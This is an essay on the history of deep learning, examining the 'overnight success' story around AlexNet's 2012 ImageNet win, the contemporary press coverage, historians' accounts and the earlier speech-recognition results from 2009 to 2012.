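# The overnight-success myth in retellings of deep learning's rise

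## The 2012 ImageNet contest and the story told about it

Deep learning uses neural networks with several layers to learn useful features from data, so that nobody has to design them by hand. It underlies today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers. Popular histories often date its rise to autumn 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest (formally the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge), a yearly image-recognition competition, by a wide margin. The network was later named AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton. The 2012 story is the retelling in which deep learning rises suddenly from that one result. People who forecast AI progress also cite it as an example of how abruptly the field can move.

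### Neural networks and backpropagation

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a fixed function. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the slides for their talk at the contest's workshop, wrote the total for a neuron with three inputs as

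x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃)

where the z's are the totals of three earlier neurons, the w's are the weights and f is the fixed function. AlexNet used f(x) = max(0, x), which passes positive totals on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the earlier neurons output 2, 1 and 3, and the weights are 0.5, 1 and −1. The total is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0. Change the last weight to +1 and it outputs 5.

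Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the pixel values of a photograph, each later layer works on the outputs of the one before, and AlexNet's last layer produces 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in the contest. The programmer chooses this layout. Nearly all of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights start as random numbers, and training has to turn them into useful ones.

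Backpropagation is the usual way to do that. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an article for the Computer History Museum, describes it as using the difference between the network's current output and the desired one to adjust the weights, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Take a photograph with the label "strawberry", to which the network assigns a strawberry probability of only 0.1. The program turns that shortfall into a single number, the loss, which shrinks as the probability climbs towards 1. It then works out how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it, so its effect is a product of effects along the way:

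dL/dw = (dL/dy) · (dy/dh) · (dh/dw)

Here w is the weight, h the output of its neuron, y the output of the network and L the loss. If several paths lead from a weight to the loss, the program computes one such product for each path and adds them up. This is the chain rule of calculus, and Krizhevsky and colleagues describe backpropagation in their slides as "just repeated application of the chain rule". Working backwards saves computation because the program can reuse the products for the last layer in every earlier layer. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next images.

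The team's full paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has the same title as the slides. It reports that the program went through the 1.2 million training images roughly 90 times and adjusted the weights after every 128 images, which comes to more than 800,000 adjustments. Training took five to six days on two GPUs, graphics processors whose parallel arithmetic makes it much faster.

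### What a convolutional network adds

A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, whereas in the simplest design every neuron in the first layer would have its own weight for every pixel. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The program slides each filter over the photograph in steps of four pixels. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the same 363 weights and adds the results. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the photograph. After some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, so that a slight shift of the object matters less.

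Because the network shares weights in this way, the slides could list 630 million connections between neurons but only 60 million weights. Sharing weights assumes that an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph. During training, the first-layer filters became detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour, though nobody had specified either. AlexNet stacks five convolutional layers and then three layers in which every neuron connects to all the neurons of the layer before, a design that has its own long history.

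### The approach that AlexNet beat

The other teams in 2012 started from hand-designed features. On the results page of ImageNet (2012), a team from Oxford described its entry as "a conventional pipeline", and this approach was typical of the field at the time.

The program first took many overlapping patches of several sizes from each photograph and described each patch using a hand-designed recipe. The most common recipe, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within the patch. The program then condensed each photograph's patch descriptions into a Fisher vector, a list of numbers that captures how the patches differ from typical ones. Oxford's Fisher vectors had about 135,000 numbers. Finally, Oxford trained a support vector machine (SVM) for each category to separate it from all the others. An SVM is a classifier that finds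 the boundary leaving the widest gap between two groups of examples.

This pipeline uses labels only at the end. If SIFT discards a detail that distinguishes two breeds of terrier, more labelled images won't recover it. In AlexNet, training uses the labels to adjust every layer, including the filters applied to the raw pixels.

### The contest and its scoring

ImageNet is a database of about 14 million labelled images, which a group under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built with the help of paid online workers. The contest used a subset with 1,000 categories. It ran from 2010 to 2017 (Li and Deng, *Where have we been?*). The organisers announced it as a complement to an older competition, PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories (ImageNet, 2010).

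Such a contest is a benchmark, meaning that it fixes a dataset, task and score so that people can compare systems. Teams train their systems on labelled images, and the organisers score the systems on a separate test set whose labels they withhold. A system that had merely memorised its training images would do badly on the test set. In 2012 there were about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 labelled validation images for teams to check their progress on, and 100,000 test images.

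The score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account of the contest, explains that they allowed five guesses because each photograph has a single label but may show several things. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a system cannot tell which of the two the label names, so it would be unfair to penalise it for listing both. Picking five of the 1,000 labels at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

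Top-5 error is a lenient measure. On the 2010 test images, whose labels the organisers had released, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, but its single best guess was wrong 37.5% of the time. Difficulty also varied widely between categories. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012) reports that the average top-5 error across all that year's submissions was 0.2% for geysers and 88% for ladles.

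### Results from 2010 to 2012

The table gives the best top-5 error of the two leading teams in each year, from Russakovsky and colleagues' record.

| Year | Winning team and method | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners: hand-designed features, SVM | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe: Fisher vectors, SVMs | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto: AlexNet | 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data | 26.2% |

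The test changed somewhat over the three years. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced 90 more with dog breeds in 2012. Still, the 2012 runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, scored about the same as the 2011 winner. Its best entry missed 26,172 of the 100,000 test images. AlexNet, using only the training data the organisers supplied, missed 16,422.

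Two figures for AlexNet are in circulation, and neither belongs to a single network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* sets out how they arose:

- One network of the kind described above had a top-5 error of 18.2%.
- Averaging the probabilities from five similar networks brought the error down to 16.4%. Networks that differ somewhat make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels part of them.
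- One network with an additional convolutional layer, which the team first trained on a much larger release of ImageNet (15 million images in 22,000 categories) and then adjusted to the contest's own data, had an error of 16.6%.
- Averaging two of these larger-data networks with the original five gave 15.3%.

The single-network error rates probably come from the validation images, since the test labels were secret, but in the team's experience validation and test error rates never differed by more than 0.1 points. The Tokyo team had also combined several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%, a gap of just under ten points. The paper's abstract compares 15.3% with 26.2%. Retellings use both pairs, usually without mentioning the averaging or the extra data.

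According to the ImageNet (2012) timetable, submissions closed on 30 September 2012. Participants received preliminary results on 8 October, and the organisers presented the outcome at a workshop in Florence on 12 October. One of Deng and colleagues' slides there listed "promising techniques" from the contest, one for each year: a feature-coding method for 2010, improved Fisher vectors for 2011, and convolutional neural networks for 2012.

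### The 2012 story and its five claims

The strongest version of the story goes like this. Neural networks had seemed promising in the 1980s, but they failed and lost the respect of serious researchers. Then, in autumn 2012, three people from Toronto entered one in the ImageNet contest and cut the error rate by about ten percentage points, compared with an improvement of two or three the year before. Nobody had expected it. Deep learning had worked for the first time, and researchers in computer vision, then in the rest of AI, abandoned their old methods for it.

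That paragraph contains five claims that evidence can check, and tellers differ in how strongly they put each of them.

1. It began with one contest. Pinecone's *AlexNet and ImageNet*, a software company's tutorial with the subtitle "The Birth of Deep Learning", traces the whole revolution to 30 September 2012 (in fact the deadline for submissions).
2. This was the first real success. Pinecone's wording is more careful than that: AlexNet was the first "widely acknowledged" successful application of deep learning.
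3. Neural networks had been dead until then. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, quote a milder version from Hinton and two other pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who wrote that the mainstream of computer vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before the 2012 contest.
4. Nobody expected it. The title of Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* makes room for a few exceptions. In Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*, a book chapter, the network "stunned the AI community".
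5. The field converted at once. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and that almost all did afterwards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, put the switch at "the next year or two".

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Hsu credits AlexNet with "kick-starting" today's AI but also mentions earlier successes in speech recognition, as well as four image contests that a Swiss lab won with a convolutional network. If those successes count as real, they weaken the claim of a first success but not the claim of a rapid conversion.

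Different parts of the story need different evidence. Speech-recognition papers and contest records from before October 2012 help show whether everything began with one contest and whether AlexNet was the first success, but they contain little about what people expected. The best evidence for that is predictions made before the result, because anyone recalling their expectations later already knows how things turned out. The dates and origins of AlexNet's parts help show whether neural network research had really died. Trends in error rates can show how large the jump was, but not whether people expected it. How quickly researchers switched to deep learning depends on whom one counts. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in the 2013 contest used deep convolutional networks, which is strong evidence about people who chose to enter that contest but much weaker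 evidence about the rest of AI.

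## How the story was told from 2012 to 2026

On 23 November 2012, six weeks after the ImageNet workshop in Florence, the New York Times published a long article on deep learning, which ran on the front page of the next day's paper. In the article, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, Markoff (2012) reported "startling gains" in computer vision, speech recognition and drug design but did not mention AlexNet's win.

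Markoff's lead example was a contest for the drug company Merck, which a team of Hinton's students had won in October. He then described the Swiss lab IDSIA, whose program had beaten people at recognising German traffic signs in 2011, an image-recognition experiment at Google, and Microsoft's new speech software. He left out AlexNet, though he probably knew about it. He quotes Hinton, whose team had built it, and LeCun, who had been at the workshop in Florence. The Google experiment even used photographs from ImageNet, which Markoff describes only as a library of 14 million pictures. Perhaps a drug company's prize made a better newspaper story than an academic workshop.

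Markoff's article supports part of the 2012 story. LeCun told him that such jumps in accuracy were "very rare indeed", and Markoff placed the news in "recent months", so the sense of suddenness was there from the start. But Markoff was describing a series of results in several fields, and he said that products such as Google's Street View already used the technique.

### The Merck contest

Merck wanted software to predict which molecules would act strongly on a given biological target, since a good prediction can spare chemists a laboratory test. Kaggle, a company that organises data-science competitions, hosted the contest. Contestants received fifteen data files, one for each target, in which long lists of numbers described the chemical structures of thousands of molecules. (The Times first printed that there were fifteen molecules, and had to publish a correction.)

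*Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov, 2014) traces the use of neural networks in this area of chemistry back to the 1990s. But those early networks tended to have a single small layer between input and output, and chemists had come to prefer other methods, such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

The Toronto team trained deep networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that no neuron can come to depend on particular others. This helps prevent overfitting, in which a large network learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. AlexNet also used dropout. *Dropout*, the abstract of a talk at the NIPS machine-learning conference that December, credits the technique with "new records for object recognition and molecular activity prediction",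 so the lab itself presented image recognition as one of two examples.

Dahl and colleagues put the winning team's relative improvement in accuracy over Merck's internal baseline at about 15%. All the contestants had the same training data and the same descriptions of the molecules, so their learning methods must account for most of the differences in their results. The 15% can't be compared directly with AlexNet's lead at ImageNet, which was measured against the best rival team rather than a company's own system. For their 2014 paper, Dahl and colleagues trained related networks on 19 public datasets and again reported better results than with the older methods, though they were testing their own approach.

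Anthony Goldbloom, Kaggle's chief executive, told Markoff that this was "the first time that deep learning won". He presumably meant on Kaggle, since the same article describes the Swiss lab's contest win of the year before. Still, within weeks of the Florence workshop, he was already crediting a different contest with the first success. Goldbloom was more impressed that the dataset was fairly small, because neural networks usually needed very large ones. That is in tension with later accounts in which deep learning could not succeed until ImageNet's million photographs were available.

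### Different beginnings in 2012 and 2013

Readers took different stories from Markoff's article. Two days after it appeared, the blog Mind Hacks (2012) recommended it, reporting that Hinton's team had easily won a drug-design competition. On 28 November the website Kurzweil AI published an interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA. The interviewer cited the Times for the traffic-sign win. The data-science site KDnuggets passed the interview on as *How Deep Learning Keeps Winning Competitions* (2012).

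Slides from Microsoft Research (2013) reproduce the Times headline and then turn to speech recognition, where the company had cut the error rate from about 23% to under 15% after a decade without progress. A slide from Merck shows the same headline beside the Merck contest. Both companies began the story with a development they had a stake in, rather than with ImageNet.

MIT Technology Review put deep learning on its list of breakthroughs in April 2013 (*The 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2013*). Its article, partly reposted on a blog as Tech Breaks' *Deep Learning* (2013), begins with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's move to Google. The recent advances it lists are Google's image experiment, speech recognition on Android phones, a Microsoft lecture with live translation and the Merck contest. It then reports that Google had bought a start-up co-founded by Hinton, whom it introduces as a member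 of the team that won the Merck contest. The start-up belonged to Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who created AlexNet. In Understanding AI in 2024, Timothy B. Lee described the same purchase as a consequence of AlexNet and gave the price as $44 million.

Computer scientists did hear about the ImageNet result early. *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, a June 2013 news article in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, reports error rates of 16% against 26%. In it, the Oxford vision researcher Andrew Zisserman calls the improvement "staggeringly impressive" and expects it to have a big impact on the field. But the article covers Microsoft's speech work first, and it dates the change in neural networks' fortunes to about 2005.

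The explanation was also different, because much of the excitement in 2013 was about unsupervised learning, in which a network first looks for patterns in unlabelled data and then trains on labelled examples. John Platt of Microsoft said that this first stage "gives the network a shove in the right direction". AlexNet, however, had won using only labelled images. A reader in mid-2013 could therefore have learned of the contest result and still come away with a different cause and starting date for the boom.

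### When ImageNet became the starting point

In a 2015 review of deep learning in Nature, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that most researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. They presented the contest as the end of a long period of neglect, which had affected them too, and many later writers have used their remark to make the same point.

Not all magazine writers followed. Fortune's 2016 article *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* refers to "decades-old discoveries" in the line below its title, and it starts with speech recognition on phones. The same year, Bengio wrote in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* that the first products came out in 2012 for understanding speech, and that applications for images followed shortly after.

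By 2016, the New York Times was starting the story at a different point. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a very long magazine article, centered on Google Translate and the company's research group, Google Brain. It gave the ImageNet contest one short paragraph and wrongly described ImageNet as an open-source collective. The paper that Lewis-Kraus said "made Brain famous" reported the Google experiment that Markoff had mentioned four years earlier. Lewis-Kraus also gave three timescales: nine months for the new Translate, five years for Google Brain and seven decades for neural networks. The same history can look sudden or slow depending on which timescale a writer picks.

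By 2017 some accounts put the ImageNet contest at the center of the story. Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet* quotes the journalist Dave Gershgorn as writing that if one had to trace the AI boom to "a single event", it would be the news of the 2012 ImageNet results. Retellings tend to leave out the "if". A later article in MIT Technology Review jumps from Hinton's work on backpropagation in 1986 to the 2012 paper, after which AI "seemed to wake up overnight" to the outside world. In 2013 the same magazine had included speech recognition and the Merck contest among its examples.

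Sceptics also dated the revival to 2012. In *Deep Learning*, which lists ten concerns about the technology, Marcus (2018) wrote that papers such as AlexNet's had "reignited" the field, and he acknowledged similar work by Cireşan's group at IDSIA.

The Turing Award for 2018, often compared to a Nobel Prize, narrowed the story in another way, by attaching the rise of the whole field to three people. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton received it for "breakthroughs that have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing", according to the text accompanying their paper *Deep Learning for AI*. That wording doesn't mention a contest or a date.

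Two books then supplied the scenes that later writers reuse. In *Genius Makers*, the reporter Cade Metz describes LeCun standing up in Florence and declaring AlexNet a turning point. In her memoir *The Worlds I See* (2023), Fei-Fei Li describes flying from California to Italy, with a baby at home, because the result had astonished her. Lee's article for Understanding AI draws on both books. Hsu's 2025 article for the Computer History Museum lists them as its only references and thanks Hinton for reviewing the text. Accounts like these that agree about Florence are therefore largely repeating the same witnesses.

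The list of causes hardly changed over these years. In 2013, Communications of the ACM credited improved algorithms, more data and faster computers. In 2024, Lee listed neural networks, data and graphics processors, but attached a visionary to each: Hinton, Li, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Lee also had all three causes come together in AlexNet on one October day.

The table compares five of these accounts with the claims of the 2012 story. "Partly" means that an account contains a weaker version of the claim, and some entries are judgement calls.

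| Account | Began with one contest | First real success | Neural networks dead before | Nobody expected it | Field converted at once | Earlier speech work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markoff, 2012 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Prominent |
| Communications of the ACM, 2013 | No | No | Partly | Partly | Only as a forecast | Comes first |
| Lewis-Kraus, 2016 | No | No | Yes, within AI | Partly | Yes, in industry | Google's own |
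| Understanding AI, 2024 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | In a quotation about graphics processors |
| Hsu, 2025 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | One sentence |

None of the five presents AlexNet as the first real success. Lee, who dates the boom from AlexNet, also reports that LeCun's networks once read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. The claim of a first success seems to appear mainly in shorter pieces and in subtitles such as Pinecone's "The Birth of Deep Learning". Lee mentions speech only once, when he says that Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia's chips in 2009. He uses this to explain how Hinton came to value the chips, rather than presenting it as an earlier success.

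These texts are a hand-picked set, nearly all in English and many from American outlets. One front-page article is enough to refute the idea that everybody dated deep learning's rise to ImageNet from the start, but hand-picked examples cannot show how common each version was or in which year the contest became the usual opening. That would require a count based on a random sample of articles from each year. Subject matter also complicates the comparison, since an article about Google will start with Google and a museum that is releasing AlexNet's code will start with AlexNet.

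### The historians' gradual revival

Historians and sociologists who have studied the period describe a slower rise. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the historian Thomas Haigh writes of a "gradual revival of neural networks" that took place largely outside the leading AI departments, among psychologists, engineers and physicists.

Some of Haigh's evidence comes from teaching, conferences and commercial products. Neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. In 1995 the new standard textbook gave them one of its 27 chapters, and at about the same time they entered the second-year AI course at Manchester, where Haigh was a student. The professor in charge of AI there told him in 1994 that the field had perhaps three "islands of success", of which neural networks were the most recent. NIPS, the conference where much of this work appeared, began in 1987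 and by the 2010s had outgrown the main American AI conference. Cheque-reading machines that used neural networks went on sale in 1996.

Haigh gives AlexNet an important place, as the "most dramatic demonstration" of techniques that had already matured. He mentions the drug-discovery and traffic-sign contests in the same paragraph and credits "these triumphs", in the plural, with the investment boom that followed. He also includes the speech work of 2009, drawing on Metz's *Genius Makers*. Lee used the same book but left the speech work out of a shorter retelling. Because Haigh relies on Metz, his account of the last years before 2012 is not fully independent of the popular one. He accepts from Metz that neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

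Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) open *La revanche des neurones* ("The revenge of the neurons") with the scene in Florence, which they describe as well on its way to becoming legendary. They tell it in the words of a French vision researcher they interviewed in March 2018. In the researcher's account, Hinton knows nothing about computer vision and has locked a student of about 17, who comes from nowhere, in a box until the program works. The best rivals have error rates of 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68%.

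The anecdote is right about the gap of about ten points, and the contest's records list the runner-up's error rate as 26.2%. Krizhevsky was a graduate student who, according to Hsu, had already written software for convolutional networks and trained one on a smaller image collection. The anecdote also undercuts the claim that neural networks had died. Li asks LeCun whether these models differ fundamentally from the ones he invented in the 1980s, and he replies, delighted, that they are exactly the same.

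Cardon and colleagues then argue that nothing about the method was new and that the real story is a long quarrel between symbolic researchers, who saw thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules, and connectionists, who held that intelligent behaviour could emerge from many simple units adjusting their connections. The three searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for terms typical of each camp. The web page for the English version, *Neurons spike back*, lists 106,278 connectionist and 65,522 symbolic publications. They then compared how many cited publications each camp had over time. The connectionists moved clearly ahead in the mid-1990s, well over a decade before AlexNet.

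Their interviewees remember the same years as a terrible winter. Between 1995 and 2007, conferences rejected papers on neural networks, and funding was scarce outside one Canadian institute. The vision researcher recalls that when LeCun visited his lab, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. The chart's search terms partly explain why it differs from these memories. They count expert systems, logic programming and similar work as symbolic but leave support vector machines out of both camps, so neural networks could overtake the symbolic side while losing to support vector machines. A search for "artificial neural network" also picks up applied papers from other sciences, including chemistry. The chart is good evidence that research on neural networks had not stopped, but it has little bearing on whether vision researchers took them seriously.

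The critics objected to neural networks because training them is not a convex problem. In a convex problem, a program that keeps reducing the loss will reach the lowest possible value. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem. The loss of a neural network can have many separate dips, and nobody could guarantee that training would end in a good one. In 2007, after NIPS had turned their papers down, the connectionists took participants by bus to a Vancouver hotel for their own meeting, where LeCun gave a talk called "Who is afraid of non-convex functions?".

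On this account, the connectionists won by persuading others to care less about mathematical guarantees and more about accurate predictions on large, messy collections of real data. That explains why the ImageNet contest could matter so much in 2012. After years of argument over what should count, it supplied data of this kind and a score that opponents had to accept. The gradual revival the historians describe is compatible with a large, sudden drop in the error rate, because people, institutions and standards of proof can shift slowly before a result that arrives in one day.

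### Why credit narrows to a few names

Two ideas from the sociologist Robert K. Merton help explain why stories of discovery leave people out. In a 1961 essay, he argued that it is normal for several people to make a scientific discovery independently. Even when a discovery seems to belong to one person, others were often close behind and gave up or never published once they learned that somebody had beaten them. In 1968 he described what he called the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. When a famous scientist and an unknown one work together, or reach the same result separately, the famous one tends to get most of the credit.

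The first idea fits deep learning only loosely. Speech recognition, traffic signs and drug molecules were different problems, so these were not several discoveries of one thing. AlexNet and the IDSIA networks are the closest match, because both were convolutional networks trained on graphics processors to win image contests. Who deserves credit for that is still disputed.

The Matthew effect is easier to find. George Dahl, who had earlier worked on some of the first successful deep networks for speech recognition, led the team that won the Merck contest, but Markoff's article does not name him. A photo caption in the article describes the winners as a student team led by Hinton, and Mind Hacks called them Hinton and his team two days later. Markoff credits the Google experiment to Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng, both senior figures. Quoc Le, whom Lewis-Kraus describes as the project's first intern,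 was the paper's lead author.

Later success can also change how earlier events are told. When Li presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave her a poster rather than a talk. Shares in Huang's company had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. Lee's story presents both as visionaries because of what happened later. Later influence may also explain why ImageNet outlasted Merck as the starting point, although the same lab won both contests in the same month. ImageNet had a public scoreboard, and the next year's entrants copied the winner. Hsu defends choosing by influence when he writes that the Swiss wins of 2011 came on smaller datasets and did not change the field. That is a fair reason to call AlexNet the most consequential result, but retellings easily go on to call it the first, which his argument does little to support.

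The network carries the name of the graduate student who built it, which is the reverse of the Matthew effect, in which credit goes to the more famous researcher. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told Hsu that Sutskever had thought they should do it. "Alex made it work," he said, "and I got the Nobel Prize."

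## Speech recognition results from 2009 to 2012

Hinton's group in Toronto published its first speech results with deep networks in 2009, three years before AlexNet. By August 2012, both Microsoft and Google were using such networks in products. This work is evidence against the 2012 story's claims that deep learning began with one image contest and that AlexNet was its first real success.

### How a speech recogniser worked in 2009

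The program first cut a recording into short overlapping slices called frames. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used 25-millisecond frames in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* and started a new one every 10 milliseconds, so a second of speech gave about a hundred frames. A hand-designed procedure then reduced each frame to 39 numbers describing the rough shape of the sound's spectrum, its loudness and how both were changing. Like SIFT in computer vision, the procedure discarded whatever its designers considered irrelevant.

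A hidden Markov model represented the order of the sounds as a path through a chain of unobserved states. In a simple system, each phone (a speech sound, such as the "k" in "cat") had three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. From one frame to the next, the path either stayed in the same state or moved on, with probabilities estimated from training recordings.

The program also scored how well each state fitted each frame, using Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian is a bell curve, extended here to 39 dimensions, and a mixture adds several Gaussians to form a curve of almost any shape. During training, the program fitted one mixture to all the frames from each state. A new frame scored high for a state if it landed where that state's mixture was high.

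The score of a whole path multiplies these parts together, frame by frame:

score = ∏ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) · p(xₜ | sₜ)

Here xₜ is the frame at time t and sₜ the state. The first factor comes from the Markov model and the second from the Gaussian mixture. The program searched for the path with the best score, and a separate language model gave higher scores to likely word sequences.

Deep networks replaced only the second factor. A network takes in a frame and outputs a probability for every state, p(s | x), which is the wrong way round for the formula. Bayes' rule turns it over:

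p(x | s) = p(s | x) · p(x) / p(s)

Since p(x) is the same for every state, the program can ignore it and divide the network's output for each state by that state's share of the training frames. Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 0.6 and state B 0.3, but A makes up 12% of the training frames and B 3%. A then scores 0.6/0.12 = 5 and B scores 0.3/0.03 = 10, so the frame is stronger evidence for B.

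The Markov model, the language model and the search stayed the same, and even the training labels came from the old technology. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that a trained Gaussian-mixture system first labelled each training frame with its state, and the network learned to predict those labels. One advantage of the network was that it could use a longer stretch of sound. Mohamed and colleagues gave theirs 11 frames at a time, about an eighth of a second. The usual Gaussian mixtures gained much less from extra frames, because they worked best when their inputs were nearly independent of each other, and neighbouring frames are very similar.

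### The hybrids of the early 1990s

This division of labour was about twenty years old. Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan described it in a 1993 book, *Connectionist Speech Recognition: A Hybrid Approach*. The networks of that time had a single layer between input and output, and Hinton and colleagues write that the gains were too small to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures. Neural networks remained in use as a source of extra input features for Gaussian-mixture systems.

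In *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, a feature article on Microsoft's research site (Chang, 2011), Dong Yu of Microsoft explains why neural networks had fallen behind: "It all came down to performance." Gaussian-mixture systems had pulled ahead once researchers learned to train them directly to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yu's colleague Li Deng (not the Deng who helped to organise the ImageNet contest) recalls in *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing* (Deng, 2015) that most speech researchers who understood the obstacles moved away from neural networks, in many cases to other kinds of layered model. The claim that neural networks had been dead is therefore too strong for speech, although they had certainly lost to Gaussian-mixture systems.

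### The 2009 workshop and the TIMIT result

In 2009 Deng, Yu and Hinton organised a NIPS workshop called *Deep Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications*. Its abstract describes "virtually no effective communication" between machine-learning and speech researchers who favoured deep models.

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented results on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences used to test how well a program recognizes phones, the individual sounds of speech, rather than words. They trained on 462 speakers and tested on 24 others. Their best network had a phone error rate of 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier system in their comparison, a relative reduction of about 6%. Before using any labels, they trained each layer in turn to model the patterns in the layer below, an unsupervised first stage that Hinton and two co-authors had introduced in 2006. They ran the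 training on a graphics processor, where one pass through the labelled data took about 13 minutes.

A sceptic in 2009 could reasonably have been unimpressed by the first results. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that another team achieved a similar improvement on TIMIT at about the same time by refining older methods, and that gains on TIMIT often fail to carry over to harder tasks. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, who were all involved in the work, call the first results "only slightly superior" to the best rival system in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (2013). In 2010, Dahl and colleagues reduced the error on TIMIT to 20.5% in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*.

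According to Deng, Microsoft stayed interested partly because of the kind of mistakes the network made. It did worse than his group's model on short vowels, which its wide window tended to blur, but substantially better on most other sounds.

### Voice search and telephone calls

George Dahl, who later led the winning Merck team, joined Microsoft as an intern in June 2010. Earlier networks had predicted phones, but Yu proposed that the new one predict senones, much finer units that depend on neighbouring sounds. State-of-the-art recognisers already used thousands of them. Dahl, Yu, Deng and Alex Acero described the result in *Context-Dependent Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012). They used 24 hours of spoken queries from Bing's mobile search, full of background noise, accents and hesitation. The share of queries with at least one mistake fell from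 36.2% to 30.4%, a relative reduction of 16%.

Frank Seide of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory heard Yu present this work in October 2010 and wanted to try it on Switchboard, a standard benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) used 309 hours of training speech and cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Seide told Chang that he had hoped for a relative reduction of 16% to 20%. Training took about 20 days, and he tested the unfinished network every few hours as the reduction passed 20% and settled above 30%.

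Hinton and colleagues reproduce the steps in between, which help to separate the causes.

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours of training speech | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 29.4% |
| The same with ten neighbouring frames added | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, same number of weights | 19.6% |
| Better state labels for the training frames | 18.6% |
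| Smallest weights removed | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker, several systems combined | 18.6% |

A network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) beat the Gaussian mixtures by less than two points, even when it was large and had modern outputs and a wide window. That fits the disappointment of the 1990s. Increasing the depth to seven layers without adding weights gained another six points. The unsupervised first stage accounted for less than one point.

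The last row is a reason for caution, because the old approach did equally well with over six times as much training speech and a good deal of extra machinery. The deep network's advantage was that it matched that result with 309 hours of training speech and one pass through the recording, without adapting to the speaker.

Seide presented the paper on 29 August 2011 at the Interspeech conference in Florence, where the ImageNet workshop took place more than a year later. The Microsoft team then presented the result to machine-learning researchers at the ICML conference, in a paper with the same title (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012).

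### The joint paper of 2012

Hinton and colleagues' paper, by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, appeared in a signal-processing magazine in November 2012. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the four groups had drafted it more than a year earlier, so it was almost certainly not a response to AlexNet. The paper collects results on several large tasks, and the relative reductions below are calculated from its error rates.

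| Task | Training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole queries) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
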